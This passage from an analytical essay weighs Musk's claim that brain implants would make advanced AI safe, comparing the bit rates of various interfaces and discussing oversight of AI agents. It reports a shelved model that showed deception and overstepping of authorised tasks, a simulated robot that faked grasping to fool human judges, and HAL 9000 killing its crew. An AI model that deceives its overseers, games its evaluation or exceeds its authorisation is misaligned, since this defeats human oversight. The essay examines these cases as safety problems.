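*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most impressive record, though not the fastest. A 45-year-old man with ALS used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced 1.96 million words at an average of 56 per minute, and rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct at the first attempt and another 26% as mostly correct. Every 80 milliseconds the software estimated which speech sounds he was attempting, and a language model then picked the most likely words. The system therefore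 relies on the predictability of English, which is also why English carries only about one bit per character.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Two thumbs on a phone (assumed speed) | 36 | 3.0 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Home speech implant, Card and colleagues | 56 | 4.7 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 75 | 6.3 |
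| San Francisco speech implant | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced keyboard typing | 120 | 10 |
| Narration aloud | 160 | 13.3 |

The bit rates use the same conversion as before and are not reduced for errors. The fastest speech implants in the table are much faster than typing with thumbs but about half as fast as ordinary speech.

One detail in Card and colleagues' study favours Musk. The man began by trying to speak aloud, but his muscles held him back to about 30 words per minute. When he switched to mouthing the words silently, which tired him less, he sped up to more than 50. The neuroscientist Frank Willett (2025) quotes the same man as saying that attempting to speak is "like you're stuck in quicksand", and hopes that decoding imagined speech will be faster still. It may be, but Willett is aiming for conversational speed, which healthy people already have. Software that decodes imagined speech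 would also have to distinguish the words someone wants to say from those they are reading or trying to keep to themselves.

### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second, and calls it over 20 times faster than Neuralink's initial results. Paradromics played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded activity in the part of the cortex that handles hearing, and measured how well software could identify the tones from the recordings.

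The sheep experiment is a good test of how much information the implant can pick up, but the sheep only had to hear sounds from a loudspeaker, not choose anything or send a message. Zheng and Meister would expect a high rate here, because they think the senses handle far more information than a person can act on. The result is therefore not comparable with Arbaugh's cursor score, which measures how fast a person can send information. Paradromics (2026) has since announced that its first human participant used the implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone, which is much closer to the kind of output Musk needs.

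### A megabit by 2029

In August 2024 Musk told Fridman that Neuralink would reach 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and that "maybe" in five years "we might be at a megabit", a million bits per second. He seems to have meant the rate of communication, because he added that this would be faster than anyone could communicate by typing or speaking. A megabit per second of raw data would be easy to reach, since a thousand electrodes sampled thousands of times a second already produce more than that.

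At five bits a word, a megabit per second is 200,000 words per second, about the length of *Moby-Dick*. Going from 10 bits per second in December 2026 to a megabit per second by August 2029 would require the rate to double about every two months. Between July 2024 and January 2026, Neuralink's best reported cursor score rose from 9.51 to a little over 10 bits per second. Even 100 bits per second, Musk's first milestone, would require someone to compose 1,200 words per minute.

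## Would merging make advanced AI safe for people?

Even if Neuralink reached a megabit per second and its users had that much to communicate, Musk would still have to support premise 5 by explaining how this made them safer. He tends to treat several different dangers as one: a friendly AI could leave people with nothing useful to do, a few companies or governments could own all the powerful AI, or an AI could pursue aims that nobody meant it to have. In his 2018 interview with Axios, he offered symbiosis as the answer to all of them. A faster link would not help equally with each.

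### Talking to a tree

It is unclear why a friendly AI would mind if talking to people were like talking to a tree. A computer already goes through roughly 300 million processor cycles between a fast typist's keystrokes, and it can do other work in the meantime.

Even if the delay did matter, Musk's implant wouldn't remove it. His figure for computers, a trillion bits per second, is 100 billion times a fast typist's 10 bits per second. An ordinary speaker says a word about every 0.4 seconds, and slowed down by that factor would take about 1,200 years per word. A megabit-per-second link would cut this to a little more than four days, a huge improvement but still slow enough for Musk's comparison to talking to a tree to largely apply.

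People might also become irrelevant because they have nothing useful to add. In 2005, two amateur chess players with three computers won an online tournament open to any team of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Bandwidth hardly matters here, because picking one of the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position takes about 5 bits, and the player has minutes to send them.

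Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a general reason to expect the same elsewhere. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run billions of cycles. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Bostrom concludes that machines will eventually outclass even biologically enhanced people. An implant doesn't change this, because only the machine half of a merged pair can keep growing.

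Jack Ma answered that people needn't compete, and Musk has moved some way towards that view. In 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that retired people don't work and seem fairly happy, according to AGI 2050's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript. If he is right, being useless is a less urgent problem than he suggested in Dubai.

### The other end of the link

Musk's 2016 idea that people with fast links would collectively be the AI does not account for who owns the AI. It runs in a data centre, and its owner can change it, charge for it or switch it off, however fast customers can communicate with it. Billions of people own phones, yet Apple and Google control the operating systems on nearly all of them. Musk also told Isaacson that he had merged xAI with his social network X and then with SpaceX. Someone who connected a Neuralink implant to xAI's models would therefore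 depend on Musk's companies for both the implant and the AI.

Musk could reply that fast links would at least let ordinary people get more out of whatever AI they can use. Cheap access by keyboard would provide much of the same benefit. AI models that people can download and run themselves would protect better against a monopoly, since no company could take them back.

Spreading the power of AI widely has its own danger. Musk told Axios that anyone could cheaply build a swarm of assassin drones from face-recognition chips, small explosive charges and standard drones. If everyone merged with a powerful AI, that would include the people who wanted to build such swarms.

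### The clever servant

In 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk gave his best argument that human aims could still direct a much smarter AI. Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, and Musk suggested that humans could be a "source of will". He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but is "largely in service to the limbic system". His main example was sex. People put enormous thought into getting it, mostly without wanting children, and dating apps now add a great deal of computing to the effort. If the cortex serves the limbic system, and phones serve both, then a far smarter AI might also be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

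This does show that the most intelligent part of a system need not set its goals. But the cortex serves the limbic system because both evolved in the same body and depended on its survival. That would be true even if evolution had stacked the brain in layers, which it didn't. An animal whose cortex ignored its hunger starved, and its genes were lost. An AI doesn't depend on its users in this way, because the data centre it runs in keeps working whether or not they eat.

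A fast connection to an AI would not protect people the way that shared fate would. The jewel wasp, for example, has direct access to a cockroach's nervous system but no interest in its welfare. It stings the cockroach in the brain, and the cockroach then lets the wasp lead it to a burrow, where the wasp's larva eats it.

Musk's example of sex also weakens his argument. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, but people invented contraception, which lets them satisfy the desire without having children. An AI that tried to make the limbic system happy might find a similar shortcut. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and found that some rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour to stimulate themselves. A brain implant that can stimulate the brain as well as record from it would give an AI a much better means of taking such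 a shortcut than a phone does.

Fridman objected that human will includes more than simple urges, since people also want power or want to relieve suffering. Musk thought the desire for power was limbic too, and said not everybody wants to relieve suffering. He allowed that some goals are "fairly cerebral", like his own wish to understand the universe, and hoped AI would share that wish. But if a cortex can have purposes of its own, so can an AI, and then it doesn't need people as a source of will.

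Musk could drop the evolutionary part and say that engineers can train an AI to serve people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, proposes something like this in *Human Compatible* (2019). His machines would try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and learn about them from people's behaviour. A fast link to the brain might well help such a machine by supplying more evidence of those preferences, but it wouldn't make a machine try to satisfy them if it weren't already trying to.

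### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI pursues what the people responsible for it intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

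Letting people send information to computers faster would not obviously stop a model from exceeding its user's authorisation or deceiving the user. In the first case, the user has already stated the limits. More detailed instructions might prevent some honest misunderstandings, but telling a model to stop takes only one bit, and the hard part is knowing when to send it. A deceptive model makes that harder by misleading the user about what it is doing.

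An older experiment shows that good supervision can require little output from a person. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. The person spent less than an hour watching and judging the clips, and made about 900 choices. At one bit per choice, that is a little over 0.25 bits per second, about a fortieth of an advanced typist's rate.

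In the same project, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers responded by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see. The human judges had needed a better view, and a faster way to give their answers would not have corrected their mistakes.

### One supervisor, twenty agents

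Musk's argument is stronger for ordinary work with AI agents. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports Isaacson's warning that Steve Jobs and other pioneers of the personal computer would have been cautious about autonomous agents "not tightly connected to human control". People who direct many fast agents may not have time to instruct and check them all. They will then either slow the agents down or stop checking them, and competition will push them to stop checking. A higher-bandwidth link to the agents might let people stay involved.

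How much merging would help people supervise AI depends on what takes up their time. Someone supervising twenty agents might have to send each one a 50-word instruction every hour and read a 500-word report from each. Typing the 1,000 words of instructions with two thumbs at 36 words per minute takes 28 minutes. Reading the 10,000 words of reports at 250 words per minute takes another 40, so the supervisor falls behind. Dictating at 160 words per minute cuts the instructions to about 6 minutes, and everything fits into the hour. An implant twice as fast as speech would save only 3 more minutes, because most of the remaining work is reading and understanding the reports.

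Brain signals could also help with checking. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had people wear a cap of electrodes while watching a robot sort objects. When someone noticed the robot making the wrong choice, software tried to detect the brain's reaction and have the robot switch. This is a promising way to let people object with almost no effort, and it needs no surgery. But it carries only about one bit at a time and works only for mistakes the person can see.

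### Surgery as a safety measure

In *Human Compatible*, Russell says of merging that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere along the line. Musk might agree. He told Isaacson that no individual could stop the race to build AI, so he had chosen to take part and try to influence it. If the mistake can't be undone, surgery might be the best remedy left. But it would have to protect people from the AI that made it necessary, and there is little reason to think it would if that AI had the wrong aims.

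The threat also changes the ethics of enhancement. Project Syndicate's *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?*, by the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Agata Sagan, has an introduction that describes Musk as seeing enhancement as humanity's "only alternative to elimination" by its own inventions. An adult who wants a better memory can weigh the risks of an operation and say no. Refusing is much harder for someone who believes it means being left behind, and anyone who sells the implants has a reason to encourage that belief.

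A person might not survive even a successful merger with AI. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that nobody knows whether chips could take over the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness, or whether someone who replaced enough of their brain would still exist. Supporters of merging often think of a person as a pattern of information that could continue in different hardware. Schneider objects that a pattern can have two copies, and two separate people can't both be the original.

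Schneider's worry doesn't apply to Arbaugh, whose implant replaces nothing. It applies to a much deeper merger, in which machinery takes over most of the thinking. If Bostrom is right about brains, people may need a merger that deep to keep up with AI, because a shallow one would leave them intact but slow. After a deep merger, though, whatever keeps up with the AI may no longer be the person.

### Two timetables

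Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use a brain interface in about eight to ten years (2025 to 2027). By 2024, instead of giving a date, he said that thousands of patients should use implants safely for years before healthy people get them. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. If that number doubled every six months, it would pass 2,000 in mid-2029, and those patients would reach three years of use in mid-2032. Healthy people could start getting implants only then, and reaching most of humanity would take much longer.

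Musk expects AI to advance faster than implants. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that people would be in control in ten, according to SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary posted on an internet forum. On that forecast, AI would reach that level in about 2031, before the first healthy customer had an implant. He may be wrong about AI, as he was about implants, and slower AI progress would leave more time to develop them.

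In 2018 Musk complained to Axios that governments regulate slowly and step by step while AI improves exponentially. If the response is linear, he said, "it's quite likely the exponential threat will win." Clinical trials are also slow, for good reasons.

### From *The Builders* to *God Coded*

Musk returned to these questions in three interviews released between September and December 2026. On 23 September he told the Chinese state broadcaster's finance channel that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines, 每日经济新闻 reported. He assumed that the AI was friendly and willing to serve. His claim is plausible for such an AI, because a willing assistant does better work when it knows more about what its employer wants, but it doesn't cover an unwilling one.

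Musk addressed that harder case in his conversation with Isaacson for the podcast *The Builders*. The episode came out on 20 October, but 快科技, a Chinese technology site, reports that they recorded it on 6 August, so it doesn't show a change of mind after September. Musk said people would be unable to give binding orders to a system a thousand or a million times more intelligent than they are. He thought it might not care to rule them and would probably treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In 2018 he had compared the jungles where apes still live to "big cages" and presented the apes' situation as a fate to avoid.

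Musk looked to the AI's character for safety, and wanted it to be curious and seek the truth. As a warning, he cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. It satisfies both orders by killing them. Musk concluded that an AI should never be forced to lie. He also argued that a curious AI would want humanity to continue, because a civilisation spread over several planets is more interesting than a barren universe.

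The point about lying is sensible, and relevant to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, but an AI with accurate beliefs could still use them to harm people. Curiosity is even weaker protection, since scientists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments. Musk's most practical suggestion was that rival AI companies should test each other's new models for a week before release, because competitors have every reason to look for faults. This could have been done with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it doesn't require anyone to have an implant.

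On 1 December Tablet magazine released the first episode of the podcast *God Coded*, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) covered for its theology. According to AGI 2050, Musk said in the episode that even trillions of people could not match the computing power of machines, but that people should remain as a last backstop, even if technology greatly enhances their brains. His reason was that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas people have proved that they can survive on Earth. This suggests that he wanted people kept in case the machines break down. If he meant instead that people could overrule a superintelligence that went wrong, he was contradicting what he had told Isaacson.

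The three statements are then consistent. The AI's character keeps people safe, faster communication helps a well-disposed AI serve them, and people carry on if the AI fails. But this gives up the claim in premise 5 that human aims would stay in charge, and it makes the implant a convenience for people whom the AI already treats well.

Musk said on *God Coded* that his favourite future is the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. Many people in the Culture have a neural lace, but the AIs still run nearly everything.
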